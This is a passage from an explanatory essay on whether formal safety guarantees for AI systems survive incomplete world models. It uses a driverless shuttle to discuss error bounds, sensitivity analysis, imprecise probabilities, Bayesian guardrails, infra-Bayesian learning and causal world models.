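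Infinite systems, by contrast, have too many ways of sorting their states for any procedure to list. Most of these have no physical meaning, so Palessandro builds an infinite system in which the list is easy to write, and shows that there may still be no procedure that can always tell which items on it will matter. The system has one visible digit and an endless row of hidden ones, each 0 or 1. At each step a rule copies one hidden digit, or none, into the visible place. If the rule takes the hidden digits in order, it is easy to tell when each will matter. But a rule can also run every possible computer program in turn, a step at a time, and copy digit n only when program n stops. Digit n then ever matters if and only if program n eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

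So a complete list of variables does not guarantee that anyone can work out which of them will ever matter. But this result has little direct bearing on the shuttle. It requires an infinite system, and even in such a system anyone can compute which digits will matter up to a given date, so it would not apply to a claim limited to the shuttle's ten years of service. Kauffman could reply that Palessandro assumes a fixed set of exact states, and that no one could tell from a catalogue of every way to sort those states which way amounts to a new use for a screwdriver.

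In his latest position, Kauffman also places the difficulty outside the AI system. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, maintain that evolution and human art are unprestatable, meaning that their possible outcomes cannot all be stated in advance, whereas current AI systems are somewhat unpredictable but not unprestatable. If they are right, engineers could in principle list everything that such a system might produce, but not everything that people might then do with it.

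### Situations without sharp edges

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, objects to guarantees for another reason. He thinks the world itself is indefinite, a property he calls nebulosity. In *Rationalism's responses to trouble*, a chapter on his website Meaningness, he asks whether there is water in a refrigerator that contains only an aubergine. The answer is no for someone who wants a drink, but yes for a biologist whose sample would be ruined by the moisture an aubergine gives off. More measurements would not settle the question, because the answer depends on why someone is asking.

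A formal proof needs statements that are definitely true or false. In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, Chapman concludes that nebulosity "makes guarantees impossible" in the real world. He gives good examples of blurred categories but only asserts this general conclusion, and he says in a footnote that his partial explanations provide intuitions rather than a knock-down proof. *The Sun is Good* (2025), an essay from the Topos Institute, goes further and says there is no "ground truth" to compare a model with. It offers little argument for this and concedes that models can be wrong.

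The shuttle's engineers face blurred categories. For example, a pedestrian with one foot off the kerb may or may not be "in the road". The engineers can deal with this by counting everyone within a metre of the kerb as in the road. The new boundary is blurred too, but a mistake about someone standing a metre back does no harm. This works because danger changes gradually with distance, so the engineers can put the doubtful cases where they matter least, although this makes the shuttle slower.

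Chapman also says that formal reasoning cannot account for "unknown unknowns", because it can only treat factors that someone has specified. But a proof can cover causes without naming them if it shows that a limit holds whatever the cause, even though nobody can write an equation for a cause they have not thought of.

### What noise terms can absorb

The noise terms in the shuttle model cover some unnamed causes. Suppose 100 unlisted factors each lengthen or shorten the braking distance by 1 cm, independently and at random. Their effects mostly cancel, and the typical total is only about 10 cm because it grows with the square root of the number of factors. The engineers can measure this spread on the test track without identifying any of the factors.

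If all 100 factors pushed the same way, the total would be a full metre. A single new cause, such as a bad batch of brake fluid, can have the same result when it acts on every trip. Averaging does not remove its effect, and the spread that the engineers measured earlier does not include it. A noise term can therefore account for small influences that are too numerous to list, but not for a cause like the moon over Thule, which would have set off the radar whenever it rose in the same position.

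### Causes that must act through speed and position

A better reply looks at how an unlisted cause could do harm. A mattress in the road, a runaway pram and a protest have nothing in common as causes, but each can lead to a collision only by affecting where things are and how fast they move. Let M stand for these listed quantities and U for everything unlisted. The engineers then need two premises:

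- U can cause the harm only by way of M.
- M stays within safe limits, whatever U may be.

If both premises are true, nobody has to say what U contains. For collisions, the first is almost true by definition, since a collision is two bodies meeting at some speed. Palessandro's model gives the general idea a little formal support, because fixing what one wants to predict greatly reduces what one has to know. Predicting the visible digit over the next three steps requires only the current visible digit and at most three of the infinitely many hidden ones.

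Physics can help with the second premise. A moving body has energy ½mv², so a 3,000 kg shuttle carries about 104 kJ at 30 km/h and 12 kJ at 10 km/h. If a mechanical governor keeps the motor from driving it faster than 10 km/h on the flat, the lower figure holds whether the command to accelerate came from a software fault, a hacker or a cause that no one has imagined. Energy is conserved, so the shuttle can gain more only from somewhere else:

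energy afterwards ≤ energy before + work done by the motor + mgh + work done by outside forces

Here mgh is the energy gained by descending a height h. If the brakes failed on a hill and the shuttle descended 10 m, it would gain 294 kJ and could reach about 50 km/h. The governor would not prevent this if it limited only the motor. But the engineers can find this hazard by checking each term of the inequality. The list of terms is much shorter than a list of everything that might go wrong, and the conservation of energy is a reason to think it is complete.

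The limits have to apply to the real quantities, not just to measurements of them. The mirror at the bend makes the cameras show an empty road without moving any pedestrian. If the shuttle's software relies on those cameras to keep a safe distance, the mirror makes that limit fail. A fence or a speed governor can break, but neither depends on the cameras.

Limiting the shuttle's own energy also does not limit the harm when a small push releases energy stored elsewhere. At walking pace, the shuttle could still knock away a scaffolding pole or break a gas pipe. It can also do harm without hitting anything, for example by blocking an ambulance. The engineers would have to include these harms separately, and their list of harms may be incomplete. The reply is strongest where the machine's own motion, heat or dose does the damage, and where a physical barrier limits how much the machine can deliver.

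### Persuasion, markets and harms without a measure

Words have no comparable limit. Telling someone that a bridge is safe takes about as much energy as telling them that it is closed, and the consequences depend on what the listener believes and does next. Smith remarks that telephone companies can model connections, lines and usage, but could not model what people say to each other. An AI company can similarly cap how many messages its chatbot sends or how many people it talks to, but neither cap limits what one message can lead to, because people repeat what they hear and act on it with their own resources. Restricting the chatbot to a fixed list of approved messages would bring back something like Smith's systematic domain, but it would give up most of what makes a chatbot useful. Even an approved direction such as "turn left here" could be dangerous after a landslide.

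In markets, the reply works for some losses. A fund that buys £1 million of shares with its own money can lose at most £1 million on them, whatever makes the price fall. If it borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, it has no maximum loss, because the price can rise without limit. A regulator can forbid the second kind of trade. Harm to everyone else is much harder to bound, since one fund's sale may prompt others to sell. Kauffman's point about new uses also applies, because traders and firms invent products that existing limits don't cover.

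Some harms have no agreed measure. Chapman (2024), in *Meta-rational practices*, imagines an epidemic model that leaves out growing religious opposition to the public health measures because nobody can put a number on how strong it will become. Infections can at least be counted, but in a dispute over zoning in Berkeley, one of the Topos Institute's examples, one resident's harm may be another's improvement. The residents' models range from the conviction that the city should never change to detailed projections. The engineers therefore cannot handle borderline cases by moving the boundary towards safety, as they did at the kerb. They could agree on a substitute, such as the number of homes built or the average rent, and prove a limit on that, but residents who reject the substitute as a measure of what they stand to lose would have no reason to be reassured by the proof.

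## How much does a guarantee lose when the model may be wrong?

Engineers who can't be sure that their model lists everything relevant can still work out how much that doubt weakens a proof. Suppose the shuttle's engineers have proved that the probability of harm on any trip is at most e, as long as their model is adequate. Let A be the statement "the model is adequate here". The true risk is the sum of two parts:

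P(harm) = P(harm | A) · P(A) + P(harm | not A) · P(not A)

The proof keeps P(harm | A) at or below e, but it puts no limit on P(harm | not A), the probability of harm when the model is inadequate. At worst that probability is 1, so

P(harm) ≤ e + P(not A)

If the proven bound e is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and P(not A), the chance that the model is inadequate, is 1%, the overall bound on the probability of harm is about 0.01, or ten thousand times e. A stronger proof that lowered e to one in a billion would still leave the overall bound at about 0.01. To bring it down to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, the engineers would need to reduce P(not A) to about 10⁻⁶ or show that harm has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ even when the model is wrong, since 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. A speed governor might help them show the latter, because it works whether or not the model is right.

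A bound of 0.01 means that the engineers have not ruled out the shuttle harming someone on one trip in a hundred, though the actual rate may be lower.

It also matters whether the model fails on a few trips or on all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers have misunderstood the brakes, and that the risk would then be 10⁻⁴ on every trip. The expected number of harmful trips per million is about two, but the operator will almost certainly not see that rate in the long run, because there is a 99% chance that the true rate is one per million and a 1% chance that it is a hundred per million.

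Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a plan with many steps. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is provably safe over n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A shuttle that updates its plan ten times a second takes 12,000 steps in a 20-minute trip. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for the whole trip is only 98.8%. The formula is part of their reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. It makes the guarantee depend on how reliable the model is, but someone still has to supply a value for ε.

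### How often are careful arguments wrong?

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the total-probability formula to scientific reports about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the probability of disaster given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility of a flaw.

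To show that one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess, Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of retractions in biomedical journals. It estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws could be higher. But biomedical papers are only roughly comparable to safety cases, and many flaws would not change a paper's main conclusion.

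Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail because its underlying theory is inadequate, because the model built from that theory is inadequate, or because someone made a mistake in the calculations. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released the energy of 15 megatons of TNT, when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of the bomb's lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

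A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates mistakes in the calculations. It would not have prevented the lithium-7 or radioactivity errors, so P(not A) for a verified system comes almost entirely from doubts about the theory and the model.

Such doubts accumulate in a long argument. An influential safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, used about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival, which is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Two researchers noticed this gap only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected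 analysis put the risk even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year.

The shuttle's engineers might try to estimate P(not A) from experience with similar models. By the factor of three from the test-drive calculation, they would need a record of about 300 comparable models, all adequate, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are inadequate. They would need three million models to show that fewer than one in a million are inadequate. Nobody has such a record, and the five groundwater forecasts that Oreskes and colleagues cited had all failed.

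One could object that any figure for P(not A) is therefore a guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses catastrophic AI risks, replies to a similar objection that rough expert estimates are unavoidable whenever people have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. This is right, but rough estimates are better at undermining a strong claim than at supporting one. If the engineers know only that P(not A) is between 0.1% and 10%, they can tell that the proof alone can't justify a claim of one in a million, but they would need a much more precise estimate to justify that claim.

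Extra uncertainty about an estimated risk of one in a billion is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value would be higher. Ord and colleagues make this point in response to the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk, which they agree is true in general.

A better way to reduce the doubt is to add a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. A later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any which did not evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, old stars would not have survived the black holes that cosmic rays create. For the shuttle, two arguments that use the same list of variables would not be independent. If half the flaws in one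 also affect the other, the chance that both are flawed is 0.5%, so the second argument only halves the doubt.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind that analysis spoke publicly of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could be sure enough of any argument for the difference between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ to matter.

### Traffic lights that the model left out

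An invented example shows how a single omission can dominate the risk. Suppose that a city certifies driverless vehicles using a model that leaves out city-wide failures of the traffic lights. The vehicles cause harm on one trip in a million when the lights work, and on one in a hundred when they don't. A failure affects one trip in 1,000. The true risk is

0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

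The true risk is eleven times the certified figure. Failures of the lights account for 91% of the harm, so making the vehicles twice as safe in normal conditions would reduce the total by less than 5%. A monitor that stopped the vehicles whenever the lights went out could reduce it far more. The general bound, e + P(not A), gives about 0.001 here, which is about 90 times the true risk, because it assumes that every trip during a failure ends in harm.

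Testers could find this omission without waiting for anyone to get hurt. The probability that the failure occurs in none of n representative trips is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about 3,000 trips. They would need about 272,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful trip.

The 3,000 trips must be representative, though, and a citywide failure of the lights affects every vehicle at once. If this happens on one random day in 1,000, a large fleet that makes all 3,000 trips on one day has a 99.9% chance of missing it. The testers would need about eight years of daily driving for a 95% chance of meeting one failure. They would also have to notice it, and a log that recorded only collisions would probably contain nothing unusual, because 99 out of 100 trips during a failure end safely.

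### How strong would a hidden common cause have to be?

When engineers can't say how likely their model is to be wrong, they may still be able to defend a weaker conclusion that holds under a range of possible errors. Epidemiologists have long had to do this because a factor they never measured may have influenced both who chose a treatment and how they fared. They use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn the result.

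Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit on the error that needs only two numbers. In the shuttle's case, let r be how many times more common the hidden factor is on slow trips than on fast ones, and let s be how many times more likely it makes a collision at a given speed. The hidden factor can distort the ratio between the two collision rates by at most

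B = r · s / (r + s − 1)

In the logs, sorted by speed alone, the shuttle had 2.4 times as many collisions per trip at low speed as at high speed. Fog, the hidden factor, was present on 69% of slow trips and 2.7% of fast ones, so r is about 26. It made a collision up to 20 times as likely, so s is 20. B is then about 11.5, and the true ratio could be as low as 2.4 / 11.5 = 0.21. When the operator set the speed, the actual ratio was 2.8 / 9.6 = 0.29.

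An analyst with no record of fog could not calculate r and s, but could work out how large they would need to be. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes a standard measure of this, the E-value. It is the smallest strength of association that a hidden factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result away. For an observed ratio R greater than 1, *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives the formula

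E-value = R + √(R(R − 1))

For the shuttle's risk ratio of 2.4, this comes to about 4.2. If fog may be several times more common on slow trips and may also make collisions several times more likely, the logs cannot establish that driving slowly causes collisions.

The same calculation can support a claim as well as undermine it. After the engineers allow for fog, low speed appears to cut collisions by a factor of 3.4, which has an E-value of about 6.3. To explain that benefit away, another hidden factor would have to be about six times as common on slow trips as on fast ones and cut collisions about sixfold. An experienced attendant who slows the bus and spots pedestrians might be such a factor, but the engineers can judge whether so strong an effect is plausible. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) applies the E-value to claims that one option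 is no worse than another. Many safety claims have this form, such as that a shuttle is no more dangerous than a human driver.

Ding and VanderWeele's method requires no assumptions about what the hidden factors are or how many there are. But the analyst still has to name the action and the outcome, and the method protects only against errors in interpreting the logs. If the traffic lights never failed while the engineers were collecting data, no failure could have distorted the logs, so a large E-value offers no protection against a later failure.

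### Ranges instead of single figures

Sometimes the available data and assumptions narrow an effect to a range rather than a single number. Statisticians call this partial identification.

Suppose the engineers want to know the collision rate with the speed cap in force and have no record of visibility. In the logs, 26% of trips were slow, and these accounted for 1.88 collisions per 10,000 trips overall. The cap would not have changed those trips, so the rate under the cap is at least 1.88. The logs contain no evidence about how the other 74% would have gone at low speed. If all of them had crashed, the rate would have been about 7,402 per 10,000. This range is guaranteed to include the true rate, which is 2.8, but it is too wide to base a decision on.

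The range becomes useful if the engineers can also assume that slowing down the fast trips would not have increased the number of collisions among them. Those trips contributed 2.24 collisions per 10,000 trips overall, so the rate under the cap is between 1.88 and 1.88 + 2.24 = 4.12. The engineers can calculate this range without knowing anything about fog, but their assumption would be false if other drivers often ran into the back of a slow bus.

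Researchers often narrow such ranges by assuming they know the causal graph. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) instead trains a neural network on artificial examples drawn from every kind of structural causal model whose observed variables are discrete, such as weather recorded as "foggy" or "clear". The method therefore depends less on one particular graph, but the user still has to supply the observed variables.

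The role a modeller gives each variable can also change the answer. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) studies a variable that stands in for a hidden common cause. It derives different bounds depending on whether the stand-in is linked to the treatment or to the outcome, so using the bounds still requires causal assumptions.

They also apply only to the conditions in which the engineers collected the data. In the winter when fog froze on the road, the collision rate under the speed cap was 6.8 per 10,000, well above the upper limit of 4.12, even though slowing down still helped.

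### Sets of probabilities

Guaranteed safe AI uses sets of distributions to represent Knightian uncertainty, and these sets can also allow for conditions that differ from those in the logs. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher Isaac Levi developed theories of such sets, now called theories of imprecise probability. A common version uses a credal set, which contains every weighted average of its members.

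In the traffic-light example, suppose the engineers have thought of the failure but have little data. They believe it affects at most one trip in 200 and causes harm on at most 2% of those trips. The overall risk could be anywhere from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. If they treated every value in both ranges as equally likely, they would get a single figure of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the added precision would come from weights for which they have no evidence.

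Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people in a similar way. It may be impossible to write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so the world model would contain a set of actions each person might take, and the verifier would check the plan against all of them.

These sets cover only the possibilities that someone put in. The engineers could add a catch-all, under which anything at all may happen with a probability of up to η. The worst case is then that harm always follows, and the risk is at most

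(1 − η) · e + η

This is nearly the same as the bound at the start, with η in place of P(not A). A set of probabilities can therefore represent doubt about the whole model, but it gives a strong guarantee only if someone can justify a small η or limit the harm the catch-all includes.

### A harm bound drawn from many theories

An AI system might be able to reduce its uncertainty by learning. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that considers many theories of the world and blocks an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would be too dangerous. A Bayesian learner gives each theory a prior probability before seeing any data. It then raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The updated probabilities are called posterior probabilities.

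Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise people who hold different theories. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the person who is right. If the committee always uses its most pessimistic member's estimate, it will never underestimate the danger, but it may also never act. The guardrail therefore has to leave out theories that have become implausible.

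To do this, it ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

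Three invented theories about junctions show how much depends on α:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The lights always work | 90% | 10⁻⁶ |
| The lights sometimes fail, but drivers give way | 9% | 10⁻⁵ |
| The lights sometimes fail, and drivers do not give way | 1% | 10⁻² |

With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and its upper bound on the risk is 10⁻⁵. With α at 0.005, it keeps all three and the bound is a thousand times higher. The designers therefore need some idea of the true theory's prior probability to choose α, although they don't know which theory is true.

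Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which the agent earned rewards but a reward above a certain level caused a fatal explosion. The rewards followed one of 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start. A 99% guarantee would therefore require α to be below about one in 100,000. When α was very small, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was close to 1, it allowed most actions and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over the rules. Because the true rule was always among the 1,024, the experiment does not test what happens when it is missing.

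The proof requires the true theory to be in the set with a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a learner that considers only two theories of a fair coin: that it lands heads 60% of the time, or 40% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5. If heads leads by 12, which can easily happen within 150 tosses, the learner will be more than 99% sure of a false theory. A later run of tails will make it just as sure of the other one, and it will keep switching between them however much data it gets.

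For the city's vehicles, the missing theory would be one in which the lights can fail. A theory in which they never fail would fit 999 trips in 1,000 very well, but the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept could still be far too low. The theories also have to include a variable for harm, and the learner needs some information about it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theories "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" make the same predictions until the recording fails.

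### When the truth is not one of the theories

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Bayesian learners can do without it if they only need to predict nearly as well as their best hypothesis. Existing proofs that a learner will *act* well do require it. The assumption is very hard to believe in an open environment, since a complete description of a city would be far too large for any computer inside it to store.

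Even a learner with a broad set of hypotheses can behave badly in a world outside that set. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a deliberately contrived example. A learner considers only worlds in which each observation is random and depends only on the latest action. It takes the worse of two actions as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better one once the pattern breaks. This policy does well in every world the learner considers, because chance soon breaks the pattern, but in a world where the observations always alternate, the learner takes the worse action for ever.

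Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to replace realizability with a weaker assumption. An ordinary hypothesis gives exact probabilities for everything the learner may observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that a shuttle travelling below 10 km/h has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision on any trip, whatever the pedestrians do. The real street only has to satisfy at least one of the learner's partial hypotheses, rather than match a complete description.

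Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, have in mind open settings, such as when a self-driving car meets previously unknown objects whose frequency varies in complicated ways from day to day and place to place. They let the environment pick any distribution that the true rule permits, and even respond to the learner's past behaviour as an opponent would. They bound the learner's regret, the total amount by which its reward falls short of what the best action is guaranteed to earn under that rule. In two special cases, they prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

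Even with the weaker assumption, somebody must still find rules that are both true and informative, because a rule that permits every outcome is certain to be true but guarantees nothing. A limit on total regret also doesn't limit the harm on any particular trip, and a learner may have to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that neither theory has a good account of mistakes that cannot be undone, such as fatal ones. It calls the general guarantees so far "pretty weak", but suggests that infra-Bayesianism may be a step towards better ones.

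Practical work has only just begun. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It had lower worst-case regret than standard agents when the probabilities were unknown. The agent handles only problems with a limited number of outcomes and no changing state, which rules out tasks like driving through a town.

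Infra-Bayesian learners also need a fixed list of variables, though a less detailed one. Appel and Kosoy assume a fixed set of actions and possible observations, and a known formula that calculates the reward from them. The guarantee can cover a mattress on the road that is new to the learner, as long as the learner's sensors register something and the formula penalises the collision. But if the shuttle holds up an ambulance and its observations don't reveal this, the delay does not affect the reward, so the guarantee does not cover it.

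## Can an AI system learn the right causal model by itself?

Kosoy and Appel's learners start with variables chosen for them. If a capable AI system could work out the right variables and arrows by itself, engineers could extract its model instead of writing their own. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind give some support for this possibility.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

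Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The changes they consider are "local" interventions, which fix, shift or flip a variable's value regardless of the values of other variables, and random choices among such interventions with known probabilities.

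An invented case shows how an agent's decisions reveal what it knows. A controller has to choose between driving slowly and driving fast without seeing the road. Driving slowly is 3 points better if there is ice and 1 point worse if there is none. The engineers want to find p, the probability of ice after someone forces the temperature below freezing. They tell the controller that this has happened with probability q, and that otherwise someone has cleared the road of ice. The advantage of driving slowly is then

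q · [3p − (1 − p)] − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

The best controller drives fast when q is small and switches to driving slowly when 4pq reaches 1. If it switches at q = 0.5, then p is 0.5. The engineers can use the same method to find the probability of ice after someone forces the temperature above freezing. If this probability is only 0.1, temperature affects ice, and they can draw an arrow from temperature to ice.

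Richens and Everitt prove that enough questions of this kind reveal every arrow and probability upstream of the agent's utility, the score it is trying to maximise. This works for almost all decision tasks, however developers built or trained the agent. An imperfect agent gives a less precise model. If the controller may lose up to 0.2 points through its choices, a switch at q = 0.5 shows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the engineers may miss weak arrows. Conversely, an agent with an accurate enough causal model can decide well under these changes.

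### Changes outside the tested family

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment in ways that affect the agent's score. This is true of most classification tasks but not of driving, because pedestrians react to the shuttle. Kori and Russo cite later work that extends the result to tasks where actions have such effects. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This assumption does not weaken the result, because an agent would need at least as much knowledge to cope with unannounced changes.

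The fixed set of variables is a more serious limitation. The set has to include every common cause of the variables in it, even those the agent cannot observe, and the theorem does not cover changes that add a variable. Suppose two controllers respond perfectly to every combination of fog, ice and worn tyres. Their decisions must then encode the same correct model of those three variables, but the controllers could still behave quite differently at a bend where a resident has put up a mirror. The engineers could not tell from the earlier tests which one to trust.

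Even within the listed variables, the engineers would have to establish that the agent is robust before they could use the theorem. A yes-or-no variable can be left alone, flipped, or set to either value, so ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, not counting mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt also point out that rewarding an agent for robustness does not ensure that it learns a causal model, because its training data may not contain enough information to identify one.

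### General agents and rare events

A second theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), is about an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and its probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the idea to agents that cannot fully observe their environment.

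The proof again relies on choices. For example, one could ask the agent either to make an action succeed at most 30 times in 50 attempts or to make it succeed more than 30 times. Its choice indicates which it is more likely to achieve, and varying the threshold gives an estimate of the action's probability of success. Let P be the true probability of some outcome and P̂ the estimate. If the agent can handle goals with n steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then

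|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error for an outcome with a probability of one half is at most 0.11. For a brake failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 0.002, more than 20 times the probability. The agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while treating brake failure as impossible. To bring the bound below the true probability, the agent would have to handle goals with about 22,000 steps. This severely limits the theorem's use in a safety case, which is mostly about rare events.

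The method can work well for common events. Richens and colleagues tested it in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error in the extracted model fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some of them.

The extracted model may also leave some arrows undetermined. An agent can know exactly how each state leads to the next without knowing which of two variables within a state causes the other. Coping with a changed environment therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Richens and colleagues name the openness of real-world systems as one limit on learning an accurate model. They conclude that where no one can learn such a model, nothing guarantees that an agent will succeed at long tasks.

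### Two models that fit the same logs

Suppose the shuttle's logs record hard braking and wheel slip together on 10% of stops, hard braking alone on 5%, wheel slip alone on 5%, and neither on 80%. Hard braking may make the wheels slip, or slipping wheels may make the controller brake harder. A causal model with either direction can reproduce all four percentages exactly.

The engineers now consider preventing hard braking. Slip would fall from 15% of stops to 5/85, or about 6%, under the first model, but stay at 15% under the second. The engineers could not tell which model is right from more logs of the same kind. Precise timing of hard braking and slip might help, unless some unrecorded factor, such as a patch of oil, leads to both.

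Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) arranges causal questions in three layers. The lowest concerns what people observe, the middle one what would happen if they intervened, and the highest what would have happened if they had acted differently. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in the causal hierarchy theorem that answers at one layer are almost never enough to settle the questions above it. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that, for a given causal model, one can find another that gives the same answers about observations but different answers about interventions. There are exceptions, but they have measure zero in the formal statement in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), which means roughly that a causal model picked at random would have no chance of being one.

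The theorem leaves room for learning about causes, but it implies that a learner needs experiments or assumptions as well as observations. The speed-cap calculation, for instance, relied on the assumption that visibility was the only common cause. A known change can also help. If a software update makes the shuttle brake more gently, nothing else changes, and slip becomes rarer, then braking affects slip.

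### Finding the variables

So far the variables have had names. A system that learns from video has to find them in the pixels first, which is the aim of causal representation learning. Suppose the images depend on a pedestrian's distance from the kerb, x, and her walking speed, y, scaled so that the two vary independently with the same bell-shaped distribution. A learner could instead use

u = (x + y)/√2 and w = (x − y)/√2

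The variables u and w also vary independently with the same distribution, and they determine x and y. A model built on u and w can therefore produce exactly the same images. But if the pedestrian speeds up, both u and w change, so the model would represent one intervention as two.

To rule out such mixtures, researchers need labels for some of the variables, restrictions on the form of the equations, or data in which one hidden variable changed while the others did not. Engineers can collect that kind of data on a test track, for example by asking an actor to walk faster, but only for hazards they have already thought of.

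Unidentified variables are a problem for proofs too. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, point out that the internal variables of learned world models usually don't map directly to physical quantities, so verifying a system against them guarantees nothing about the physical world. The shuttle's engineers could prove that u stays below 0.4 and still not know how close the shuttle gets to anyone. Peper and colleagues propose training methods that tie internal variables to quantities such as position and velocity, but someone has to decide which quantities matter.

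Modest experimentation can greatly improve a learned causal model. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), adding a little randomness to the agents' actions made the recovered causal graphs more accurate and cut errors in adversarial tests by orders of magnitude. The models also coped with a change to the rule governing how the environment evolved. But rearranging the layout raised errors to between 1.9 and 5.3 times their earlier level, and the increase was larger with more randomness. The models had learned from the experiments how things moved in one layout, and this did not carry over to another.

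### What learned models recover in practice

The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues built had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers tested it on gravitational force and also trained it further on 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have given similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones. In the force test, three of the five laws that best fitted its answers did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

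Vafa and colleagues found a possible explanation in networks trained on records of Othello games. The networks chose a legal move about 90% of the time, but they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A driving model that did this might not distinguish an empty street from one with a child behind a parked van if drivers usually did the same thing next in both.

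Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the failure on orbits was avoidable. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring values. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, and their network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces.

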